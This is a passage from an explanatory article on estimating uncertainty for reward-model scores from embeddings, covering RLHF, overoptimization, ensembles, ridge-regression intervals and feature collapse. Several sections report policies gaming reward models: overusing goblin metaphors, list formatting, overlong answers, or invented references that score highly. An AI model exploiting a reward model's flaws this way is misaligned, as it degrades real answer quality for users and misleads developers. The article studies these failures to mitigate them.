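# Confidence intervals for reward-model scores from last-layer embeddings

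## What is a reward model, and why would its scores need error bars?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, an estimate of how much people would like the answer. Companies use these scores to train language models. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score highly more frequent. A confidence interval puts a range around a score. Ideally, the range is wider when the reward model's training data provide less evidence about the answer.

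Reward models exist because people compare answers far more easily than they write ideal ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual steps. Developers train a language model on a very large amount of text and then fine-tune it on good answers. Next, they show annotators pairs of answers, record which answer each annotator prefers, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the language model tries out answers and a numerical reward steers it towards the better ones.

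### From an answer to a number

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a pretrained language model. Developers remove the final layer, which produced probabilities for the next word, and put a much simpler one in its place. Everything below that layer is the encoder. It turns the prompt and answer into a list of d numbers, the embedding, written e. By Liu and colleagues' list, d is 768 in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in Mistral 7B and 8,192 in the LLaMA model with 70 billion parameters. The new layer is the linear head. It holds one weight for each number in the embedding, and the score is the weighted sum

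r = w·e = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_d e_d.

However large the network, then, its last step is a sum with a few thousand terms.

Annotators supply choices, never scores. In one pair from PRISM, a public dataset of preferences, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma"; the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that one. To get from choices to scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

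P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the comparisons. A pair in which the chosen answer leads by three points adds about 0.05 to this loss, and a pair in which it trails by three adds about 3.05, so the pairs in the wrong order cause most of the change in the parameters. The encoder and head normally train together. Because the loss depends only on score differences, adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt does not change it, and a score of 2.4 means little without the score of another answer to the same prompt.

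### Training a policy against the score

The language model that developers train to earn high scores is the policy, π. Its objective has two parts:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is a prompt, y an answer that the policy writes, and π₀ the policy's starting point, typically the fine-tuned model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each answer the policy writes, take the logarithm of its probability under π divided by its probability under π₀; the divergence is the average. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy comes to favour answers that its starting point would rarely have written. The coefficient β sets the price of that drift.

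Much of the research also uses best-of-n sampling, a simpler procedure that involves no training. The language model generates n answers, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The usual formula for the divergence between the selected answers and the language model's ordinary output is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 12,500 answers gives a divergence of only about 8.4.

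In mathematics and programming, automatic checkers can often test whether an answer is correct, and developers now use the results directly as rewards in training. Liu and colleagues regard this as a complement to reward models, since a checker does not measure helpfulness, tone or style.

### Overoptimization

An answer can score well because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and policy training reinforces both kinds of answer alike. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models, starting with GPT‑5.1, began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. Staff traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin"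 above other answers to the same task. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", and the habit also spread to answers written without that setting.

OpenAI does not describe what computed the reward, and an occasional mention of a goblin does little harm. But the mechanism is the ordinary one. The reward slightly favored mentions of creatures, which nobody had asked for, and training amplified this bias into a habit that users noticed.

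This problem can be measured as overoptimization, in which the score that the policy trains on keeps rising while the true quality of its answers stalls or falls. Detecting it requires knowing the true quality, but collecting enough human judgements is too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against a small model's score, the proxy reward, and measured the gold reward as optimisation proceeded.

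The gold reward rose at first and later declined, while the proxy reward went on climbing. For best-of-n sampling, with d here standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model (this β is unrelated to the penalty's). The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and beyond that point every further step of optimisation makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues expected most of the decline to come from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Suppose longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons. The reward model may then go on adding points for length well past the stage at which length helps, and the researchers had in fact seen policies produce very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

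A KL penalty limits the damage, but crudely. In the same experiments, it acted like stopping the training early. The gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty did not increase the reward at a given distance. The researchers warned that this finding might be sensitive to their training settings. The penalty measures the policy's distance from its starting point, not the reliability of the score, so it restrains the policy even where the reward model is right and the policy ought to be free to move a long way.

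More preference data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-reward experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The best gold reward that a policy could reach grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted almost as well, but growth is slow under either form. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises √(log M) by only about 40%. Developers are therefore unlikely to solve the problem by collecting more labels, so it is useful to know where a given reward model is unreliable.

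### Two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty about a preference has two sources. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise inherent in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a model's lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. For reward models, the noise is mostly disagreement among annotators, who typically agree 60 to 75% of the time according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). A million more comparisons would show precisely how often people prefer one style of answer to another, but the next annotator's choice would still be hard to predict. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the score itself, which arises when the training comparisons were few or were about something else.

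An ordinary reward model outputs a single score with no measure of uncertainty. Training keeps only the set of weights that fitted best, with no record of how many other sets would have fitted nearly as well. Two answers can therefore both score 1.7 when one resembles thousands of training examples and the other resembles none. The Bradley–Terry formula converts a pair of scores into a probability that one answer is preferred, but it gives 50% whenever the scores are equal. That can mean that annotators split evenly on such pairs, or that the model had no evidence about either answer and the scores happened to match. New labels would resolve the uncertainty only in the second case.

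### Ensembles

The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several reward models and check whether their scores agree. Coste and colleagues trained five on identical data, varying only the random seed, which changed the initial weights of the head and the order of the comparisons. If the data determine a response's score, the five models should score it similarly. Otherwise, their scores will vary with the seed.

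Suppose the five reward models give one answer scores of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and another answer −0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0. Both average 2.0, so training a policy on the average favors neither. A cautious rule uses the lowest score, which is 1.8 for the first answer and −0.5 for the second. A milder rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average; with a multiplier of one half, the answers score 1.99 and 0.5. In Coste and colleagues' gold-reward experiments, both rules eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, even when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels. In reinforcement learning, the rules reduced overoptimization, and combining them with a small KL penalty eliminated it.

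To get this protection, developers must train every member of the ensemble, hold all of them in memory during policy training, and run each one on every answer the policy writes. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, consider this impractical for large models. Some ensembles save memory by sharing one network and training only small add-on components for each member, but the policy's answers still have to pass through every member.

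A worse problem is that an ensemble's members can all be wrong together. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models from scratch so that the reward models built on them would differ as much as possible. These ensembles did better than ones whose members shared a pretrained model. Yet when the researchers trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers in list format rose to roughly 50%, against about 8% in the preference data, where lists were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones. Three of the five members produced this rise when used alone, and so did the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty reasonably well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member can extrapolate in the same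 wrong direction.

No voting rule can remove an error that all members of an ensemble share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each member's error into a part c that all J members share and a part u that is its own. If these parts are independent, the error of the average score has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J, while the expected disagreement between members is (J − 1)/J · Var(u). Adding members therefore reduces the error from u but not from c, and their disagreement doesn't reflect c at all. No other statistic computed from the scores alone can detect c either. If all five members of an ensemble wrongly add a point for lists, their scores are the same as those five accurate models would give if lists really were a point better. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as new human labels, or a further assumption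 about how the errors arise.

Gleave and Irving (2022) found in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models correlated only weakly with the ensemble's error, even on synthetic data where they knew the label noise exactly.

### Reading uncertainty from the embedding

The alternative keeps one reward model and estimates the uncertainty from the embedding it already computes. Zhang and colleagues used this idea in policy training and called their method Adversarial Policy Optimization, or AdvPO. They reason that the encoder learns most of its representations during pretraining on a wide range of text, whereas the head's few thousand weights come from the preference data alone. If the training embeddings covered the direction of a new answer's embedding well, the data have determined the weights that matter for its score. If they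 barely covered that direction, those weights could have been quite different and fit the training data just as well, so the score needs a wide error bar. When the encoder is frozen, meaning that its parameters no longer change, telling these cases apart is a linear regression problem, and one matrix summarising the training embeddings is enough to compute how the error bar's width varies between answers.

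## How does a linear readout give an interval?

Suppose for now that annotators give each training answer a numerical rating instead of choosing between two answers. With the encoder frozen, fitting the head to these ratings is ordinary linear regression, which has a standard method for computing error bars. Real reward models learn from comparisons, which changes some formulas but not the structure of the argument.

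The starting assumption is that each rating y equals the true score plus noise,

y = w*·e + η,

where w* is a fixed but unknown set of weights and the noise η averages zero. The true score is therefore exactly linear in the embedding. Everything below depends on this, and for a trained network it is the assumption most open to doubt.

### Fitting the weights

Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

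Σ (y − w·e)² + λ‖w‖²,

where the sum runs over the n training answers and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The second term pulls the weights towards zero. It also ensures that the problem has a single solution when the training embeddings leave some directions untouched. Setting the derivative to zero gives

ŵ = M⁻¹ Σ y e, with M = λI + Σ e eᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, and e eᵀ is a d-by-d table whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the ith and jth numbers in e. The design matrix M therefore records how often and how strongly the training embeddings pointed in each direction, and it does not depend on the ratings.

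For example, suppose each embedding has three numbers and λ = 1. A hundred training answers have the embedding (1,0,0), four have (0,1,0), and none has a nonzero third component. Then M = diag(101, 5, 1), a matrix with those numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the hundred ratings average 2.02 and the four average 1.25, the fitted weights are ŵ = (2, 1, 0). The regulariser has reduced the first weight by 1% and the second by a fifth. The third weight is zero only because the training data contain no information about it.

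### The error in the weights

Substituting the assumed form of y into the ridge formula splits the error in two:

ŵ − w* = M⁻¹z − λM⁻¹w*, where z = Σ η e.

The first term is noise that the fit absorbed, and the second is the pull towards zero. On the third axis of the example, z is exactly zero because no training embedding has a component along that axis, so the error there is the entire true weight.

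Ordinary length is a poor measure of this error, because it treats a mistake of 0.5 in the first weight like a mistake of 0.5 in the third. A better measure is

‖v‖_M = √(vᵀMv),

which in the example equals √(101v₁² + 5v₂² + v₃²). A mistake of 0.5 in the first weight now counts as about 5, and the same mistake in the third counts as 0.5. The weighting makes sense because a mistake in the first weight would worsen the fit to a hundred ratings, while a mistake in the third would worsen the fit to none.

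The central claim is that, with high probability,

‖ŵ − w*‖_M ≤ b.

The weights w that satisfy ‖ŵ − w‖_M ≤ b form an ellipsoid centred on ŵ. With b = 2, chosen for illustration, the ellipsoid in the example is 101(w₁ − 2)² + 5(w₂ − 1)² + w₃² ≤ 4. It extends 0.20 from its centre along the first axis, 0.89 along the second and 2 along the third.

### From the weights to a score

The error in a score is (ŵ − w*)·e. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. Multiplying one vector by M^½ and the other by M^−½ leaves their dot product unchanged, so

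|ŵ·e − w*·e| ≤ ‖ŵ − w*‖_M · √(eᵀM⁻¹e) ≤ b·u(e).

This is the interval ŵ·e ± b·u(e). The radius b is the same for every answer, and the width u(e) carries all the variation between answers. For the three axes it gives:

| Embedding | Training answers | Width u(e) | Score with b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | 100 | 0.10 | 2 ± 0.20 |
| (0,1,0) | 4 | 0.45 | 1 ± 0.89 |
| (0,0,1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 ± 2 |

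The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is tight. The weights ŵ + b·M⁻¹e/u(e) lie on the surface of the ellipsoid and give e a score of exactly ŵ·e + b·u(e), so the interval is the full range of scores that weights inside the ellipsoid can produce. Any looseness in the interval must come from the ellipsoid.

AdvPO uses the same argument. Zhang and colleagues take the fitted head of a reward model to be within b of the best possible head, measured in the M norm, and apply Cauchy–Schwarz to get b·u(e) plus a constant. They drop the constant when comparing answers because it is the same for all of them. They describe b only as a term that depends on the preference data and the permitted probability of failure.

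### How large must the radius be?

For numerical ratings there is an explicit answer. It comes from research on bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses an action, sees a noisy reward for that action alone, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the true weights lie in the ellipsoid with radius

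b = R·√(2 log(√(det M / λᵈ) / δ)) + √λ·S.

R is the noise level. The theorem requires the noise to be sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Noise confined to an interval of length 2R also qualifies, so for ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, R = 2 is always safe. S is any number at least as large as ‖w*‖, the length of the true weight vector. If M is diagonal, its determinant det M is the product of the diagonal entries.

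The term √λ·S accounts for the pull towards zero. It follows from Cauchy–Schwarz again, because M stretches every vector by a factor of at least λ.

The other term covers the noise, and it takes more work, because nobody knows in advance in which direction the noise will do the most damage. For any one direction v fixed beforehand, the sub-Gaussian condition makes the expected value of

exp(v·z/R − ½vᵀ(M − λI)v)

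at most 1. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues average this quantity over all v at once, weighting them by a Gaussian distribution with covariance I/λ. The average has a closed form,

√(λᵈ / det M) · exp(zᵀM⁻¹z / 2R²),

and its expected value is still at most 1. A non-negative quantity with an expected value of at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms gives a bound on √(zᵀM⁻¹z), which is the length of the noise error M⁻¹z in the M norm, and the determinant in the radius is left over from the averaging. The inequality is still in everyday use: *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) restates it, with λ = 1, among the lemmas leading to its own ridge ellipsoid.

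In the three-axis example, det M is 505. With R = 1, S = 3 and δ = 0.05, the noise term is 3.5 and b is 6.5, more than three times the round number in the table. The intervals become ±0.65, ±2.9 and ±6.5. The last is wider than the range of −3 to 3 that S = 3 already implies for the score of (0,0,1), because the formula adds an allowance for noise even on an axis where noise cannot affect the estimate.

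Demanding more confidence costs little. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises b only from 6.5 to 7.5.

More data can narrow some intervals and widen others. The logarithm of det M / λᵈ is a sum over directions, here log 101 + log 5 + log 1. Directions without data add nothing to it, and the terms for the other directions grow slowly as data accumulates. Suppose the developers collect another 9,900 ratings of answers with the embedding (1,0,0). The width for that embedding drops to 0.01 and the radius rises to 7.1, so its interval shrinks from ±0.65 to ±0.07. But the interval for (0,1,0) widens from ±2.9 to ±3.2 because the same radius applies to every input, even though the developers know no less about that embedding than before.

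Earlier formulas gave much larger radii still. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested their formula on a two-dimensional problem with R = 0.1, δ = 0.0001 and 10,000 rounds. With λ = 1, it gives a radius of at most 1.6, while the formula they quote from Dani, Hayes and Kakade (2008) gives about 25.

Reward-model embeddings have thousands of dimensions rather than two. If embeddings have length at most L, then det M is at most (λ + nL²/d)ᵈ, and the noise term can grow roughly as the square root of d. Suppose d = 4,096, as in Mistral 7B, with 100,000 training answers, L = 1 and λ = 1. If the embeddings have length 1 and spread evenly over all directions, the noise term is about 115R. The width of a typical training answer is then about 0.2, which gives an interval of roughly ±23R. With R = 1, that is too wide to distinguish answers whose scores differ by a point or two, even when they come from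 the training data. Embeddings concentrated in fewer directions would give a smaller determinant, but developers would rarely want to use the theoretical radius as it stands, and in practice people usually tune b.

### One answer or every answer

Most of that radius pays for a guarantee that covers all possible embeddings at once. An interval for a single answer, picked before anyone has seen the ratings, can be far narrower. The noise in its score is eᵀM⁻¹z, a weighted sum of the n noise terms. If those are independent and the training answers did not depend on the ratings, the squared weights in the sum add up to at most u(e)², and the noise stays within

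R·√(2 log(2/δ)) · u(e)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The dimension has vanished from the radius. For δ = 0.05 the multiplier is 2.7R, against 115R for the simultaneous bound.

This is the form in which the width became familiar. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, introduced an algorithm called LinUCB for choosing which news story to show each visitor to Yahoo's front page. The website learns whether the visitor clicked on the story it showed and nothing about the stories it left out. LinUCB fits a ridge regression for each story, from features of the visitor and the story to clicks. It then computes the upper end of each interval,

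ŵ·x + α·√(xᵀM⁻¹x),

where x is the feature vector, and shows the story for which this is highest. A story can win because it looks good or because little is known about it, and in the second case showing it supplies the missing data. In an evaluation on a log of more than 33 million events, the algorithm gained 12.5% more clicks than a standard one that ignored the features.

Li and colleagues give the multiplier as α = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2), which is about 2.4 for δ = 0.05. This matches the single-answer radius above with R = 1/2, because payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and √λ·S = 1, because λ = 1 and the weights have length at most 1. They add that this value may be larger than necessary in some applications, and that tuning α could increase clicks.

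The argument is flawed as applied to LinUCB because the formula needs payoffs that are independent given the features, but the algorithm chooses what to show next based on earlier clicks. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues list Li and colleagues among several researchers who made this mistake. Their own bound allows each training embedding to depend on all the earlier ratings. It also holds at every sample size simultaneously, so reward-model developers can check the interval after each new rating without weakening the guarantee. They would need both properties if they used the intervals to decide which answers annotators should rate next.

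A 95% interval for a reward model's score on a single answer misses the true score for up to 5% of the datasets that annotators might have produced. Across 1,000 answers, up to 50 intervals can miss on average. Picking the highest-scoring answers favours overrated ones, so the miss rate among the selected answers can be much higher than 5%.

Best-of-n sampling avoids this problem with moderately wider intervals. If the ratings don't influence which n candidates the language model writes, one can divide δ among them. Covering 12,500 candidates together with 95% confidence raises the multiplier on the width from 2.7R to 5.1R. Policy training is harder, because the policy's answers depend on the fitted scores and there is no short list to divide δ among. The ellipsoid covers this case too, because if w* lies inside it, every interval is correct, including those for answers that an optimiser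 found by searching for errors.

### The Bayesian route to the same width

Bayesian statistics arrives at u(e) from a different direction. Instead of treating the true weights as fixed, it gives them a probability distribution, the prior, and updates it with the data. Let each weight have a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation τ, and let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation R. *Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook on Gaussian processes, derives the updated distribution of the weights, the posterior. It is Gaussian with covariance

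(I/τ² + Σ e eᵀ/R²)⁻¹.

With λ = R²/τ², the posterior covariance becomes R²M⁻¹, and the posterior mean is exactly the ridge estimate ŵ. The score of an answer then has posterior mean ŵ·e and standard deviation R·u(e), which is the same u(e) as before, scaled by the noise standard deviation. The regulariser λ can therefore be interpreted as the noise variance divided by the prior variance of a weight.

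A 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, is ŵ·e ± 1.96R·u(e). With R = 1 and τ = 1, the three-axis example gives ±0.20, ±0.88 and ±1.96, nearly the same as the intervals in the table. A radius of 2 is therefore about right for a Bayesian interval on one answer at a time with that prior, but much too small for the 2011 theorem.

The same result also appears under the name of Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A Gaussian prior on the weights makes the scores a Gaussian process, and the scores of two embeddings e and e′ have covariance τ²·(e·e′), known as a linear kernel. *Gaussian Processes and Kernels*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh, describes Gaussian processes as "kernelized Bayesian linear regression".

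The Gaussian-process calculation starts from the prior variance of the new answer's score and subtracts the part that the training answers account for, without using the weights. With R = τ = 1, the score of (0,1,0) has a prior variance of 1. The four training answers with that embedding account for 4/5 of it, leaving 1/5, the same u² that M gives. For (0,0,1) there is nothing to subtract, so the variance stays at 1. The two calculations always agree, but this one inverts an n-by-n matrix, while M is d by d. With 100,000 training answers and 4,096 dimensions, M is much smaller.

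The credible and confidence intervals have the same formula but mean different things. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true score, given the observed ratings and the prior. For a 95% confidence interval, the percentage describes how reliable the procedure is over repeated ratings. If annotators rated the same answers again many times, with the true weights unchanged, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true score.

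Suppose the true weight on the third axis is 5. The credible interval for (0,0,1) always misses the true score, because it is 0 ± 1.96 however the annotators rate the 104 training answers. The prior, with standard deviation 1, made a weight of 5 very unlikely, and no rating could correct it. The confidence interval from the theorem does contain the true score, because the theorem requires S to be at least 5 and the interval on that axis extends at least S in each direction. But a developer who assumed an S below 5 would have no guarantee, and the ratings on the first two axes would not reveal the large weight on the third.

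## Why does the interval widen for inputs unlike the training data, and when does it fail to?

Intervals differ between answers only through the width, u(e) = √(eᵀM⁻¹e). In the three-axis example, every training embedding lay along an axis, so the diagonal of M gave the widths directly. The coordinates of real embeddings are correlated, so M also has off-diagonal entries, which a change of axes removes.

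### The width as a sum over directions

The matrix Σ e eᵀ is symmetric, so it has d perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d of length 1. These are the directions in which multiplying by the matrix changes only a vector's length. The factor for v_j, its eigenvalue, is

s_j = Σ (v_j·e)²,

where the sum runs over the training embeddings. It adds up the squared component of each embedding along v_j, so it measures how much training data lies in that direction. Adding λI raises every eigenvalue by λ and leaves the eigenvectors alone, and inverting M inverts each eigenvalue. The width is therefore

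u(e)² = Σ_j (v_j·e)² / (λ + s_j).

Each direction contributes the squared component of the new embedding, divided by the amount of training data there plus λ.

If the training set is n copies of one unit vector, then s = n in that direction, and the vector's width is 1/√(λ + n). An embedding perpendicular to all the training data has width ‖e‖/√λ, the largest possible for its length. The developers set this maximum when they choose λ, and the training data don't affect it.

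A small component in a direction with little or no training data can supply most of u². In the three-axis example, the embedding (0.99, 0, 0.14) points almost the same way as the hundred most common training answers. Only 2% of its squared length lies along the third axis, which has no training data, but this component supplies two thirds of u² and raises the width from 0.10 to 0.17.

Unfamiliar combinations of familiar features also widen the interval. Suppose the embedding has two numbers, one for whether the answer cites sources and one for whether it is long. A hundred training answers are long and cite sources, (1,1), and another hundred are short and cite nothing, (0,0). For a short answer that cites sources, (1,0), each value is common in the training data, but with λ = 1 the width is 0.71, compared with 0.10 for (1,1). This is because the ratings determine the sum of the two weights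 almost exactly, but not how it divides between citations and length.

The regulariser λ controls how much the width differs between rare directions. For unit vectors along two directions with s = 1 and s = 0.01, the widths are 0.71 and 1.00 when λ = 1, so a hundredfold difference in data has little effect on the width. When λ = 0.001, the widths are 1.0 and 9.5.

### Leverage

Statisticians call the squared width leverage. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook on regression, defines it for the training examples with λ = 0 and shows that it equals the rate at which an example's fitted value changes when its own label changes. Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and average d/n, the number of weights divided by the number of training examples. If k training examples have embeddings equal to e or −e, the leverage of each is at most 1/k.

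The rate-of-change property still holds with the regulariser. In the three-axis example, raising one rating by a point raises the score of the embedding it belongs to by 1/101 of a point for (1,0,0), which has a hundred ratings, and by 1/5 of a point for (0,1,0), which has four.

The wider the interval for a new answer, the more a single rating of that answer would change its score. If an annotator rates the answer and the developers refit the head, the score moves towards the rating by a fraction u²/(1 + u²) of the gap between them. That is half the gap for (0,0,1) and about 1% of it for (1,0,0).

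### Mahalanobis distance

The width also resembles a standard measure of how unusual a data point is, the Mahalanobis distance D. It is defined by

D² = (e − ē)ᵀS⁻¹(e − ē),

where ē is the mean of the training embeddings and S their covariance matrix. As Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, point out, D² is also a sum over eigenvectors, with each squared component divided by the variance in that direction. The difference is that D starts from the mean of the data and u from the origin.

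In one case the difference disappears. If the regression includes an intercept, a constant that it adds to every score, and has no regulariser, then

leverage = 1/N + D²/(N − 1),

where N is the number of training examples. The two measures then rank all inputs identically.

The matrix M that Zhang and colleagues use has neither an intercept nor a subtracted mean, so the rankings can differ. Suppose the embedding is a single number and a hundred training embeddings have mean 10 and standard deviation 1. With λ = 1:

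| Embedding | Mahalanobis distance D | Width u |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 13 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 |

The embedding 0 is ten standard deviations from the mean, yet its score has no uncertainty. This is correct for a head without an intercept, because 0 gets a score of 0 whatever the weight is, but it makes u a poor detector of unusual inputs in this direction.

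With more dimensions, u and D rank embeddings differently only when the embeddings vary along the direction of the mean embedding, as shorter or longer versions of it do. If an embedding differs from the mean only in directions perpendicular to it (after rescaling each direction by its spread) and λ is negligible, N·u² is approximately D² plus a constant below 1, so the two rankings agree.

Most of the evidence on how well such distances work in neural networks comes from image classifiers. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) measured the Mahalanobis distance from an image's embedding to the nearest class mean, with one covariance matrix for all classes. The full method also used earlier layers and slightly altered each image. On one pair of datasets, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, it detected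 90.9% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 45.6% for the best previous method.

Kamoi and Kobayashi investigated why this worked. They took a network trained on ten classes of small photographs and ranked the 512 directions of its embedding by variance. The top nine held about 70% of the variance and were enough to classify the photographs with 94.1% accuracy, as good as using all 512, while the other 503 gave only 20.5%. But those 503 directions alone did as well as the full distance at recognising pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar. Both had an AUROC of 94%, meaning that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image had a larger distance than a randomly chosen familiar one 94% of the time. The top nine alone reached 88%.

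Replacing the class means with a single overall mean did not change this result. This is encouraging for reward models, because their training answers do not come in classes. If reward-model embeddings behave the same way, much of the useful signal lies in directions with small s_j, and a large λ would suppress it.

### The length of the embedding

Multiplying an embedding by a constant multiplies the width of its interval by the same constant. In the three-axis example, the interval for (3, 0, 0) is three times as wide as the one for (1, 0, 0), 0.30 against 0.10, because any error in the first weight is multiplied by three. Short embeddings are more troubling for anyone using the width to find strange answers, because their intervals can be narrow even in a direction without data. The embedding (0, 0, 0.1) lies entirely in such a direction, yet its interval has a width of 0.10, the same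 as for the most familiar answer in the example.

This happens in real detectors, even when they subtract the mean. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) plotted Mahalanobis distance against embedding length for several image classifiers. In most of them, longer embeddings had larger distances whether or not the images were familiar, so the detector accepted unfamiliar images with short embeddings. Plain black or single-colour images, which should be easy to detect, often went undetected for this reason. Artificially lengthening the embeddings of unfamiliar images improved detection, and shortening them made it worse.

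To fix this, they divide every embedding by its length before computing the mean, the covariance and the distance. Across 44 classifiers, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, this reduced the average share of unfamiliar images that the detector wrongly accepted, from 42.5% to 34.9%. It helped in 41 of the 44 classifiers, and two of the three exceptions came from a training recipe that already produced embeddings with well-behaved lengths.

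Developers can also normalise a reward model's embeddings, but they would have to fit the head to the normalised embeddings as well as use them to compute the width. The interval bounds the error of a score that the head computes from e, so if only the width uses normalised embeddings, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument no longer covers the score. Models in the LLaMA and Mistral families already normalise the vector after their last layer and then multiply each number by a learned constant. If a reward model takes its embeddings after that step, their lengths should vary less than they did in the image classifiers.

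### Feature collapse

The width measures only how unfamiliar an input is in the encoder's embedding space. If the encoder gives two answers the same embedding, they get the same score and the same interval, however different their text is. Suppose the embedding encodes whether an answer cites sources but not whether those sources exist. An answer full of invented references then gets an embedding close to those of well-sourced training answers, and so receives a high score and a narrow interval. No choice of λ or b can correct this, because the head receives only the embedding, which doesn't contain the missing information.

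Researchers call this feature collapse. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, demonstrated it on points in a plane. They trained a network to separate two clusters and then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The network mapped the whole plane onto a line and placed a point far outside both clusters on top of one of them.

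One experiment tested how well two methods that place a Gaussian process on top of a trained encoder could distinguish photographs like those in the training data from pictures of house numbers. With an ordinary encoder, one method had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than guessing, although it classified the familiar photographs with 93.6% accuracy. The other method's AUROC was 0.876. With an encoder constrained to preserve distances, both reached about 0.96. The two encoders also had different architectures, so the constraint may not account for the whole gain.

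Part of the cause in those methods was the training objective, which penalizes the determinant of the training examples' covariance matrix. This determinant shrinks as the examples' embeddings move closer together or onto a line. Reward models normally train without this penalty, but preference training can also erase distinctions that would have marked an answer as strange, because nothing in the Bradley–Terry loss keeps the embeddings of two answers apart if they deserve the same score.

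Pretraining has the opposite effect, because a language model must distinguish many texts to predict their next words. How much of this ability survives preference training probably varies between encoders. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, found that model size and starting point affected results more than other design choices, and that models already tuned for reward modelling were better starting points than general-purpose ones. Those results cover accuracy and calibration on preference data, and an encoder could improve on both while discarding more of the information that distinguishes unfamiliar answers.

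There is some direct evidence that bad answers can remain detectable. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with an information bottleneck, which pushes the network to discard everything about an answer except what predicts preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model's flaws had large Mahalanobis distances from the answers of the fine-tuned model that policy training started from, even though the bottleneck might be expected to make collapse worse. The result does not transfer directly to u(e), because they measured distance in a specially trained space and from the starting model's answers, not from the reward model's training data.

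### Encoders that preserve distances

The usual proposal for preventing collapse is to constrain the encoder during training. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, require that for any two inputs x and x′ the encoder h satisfies

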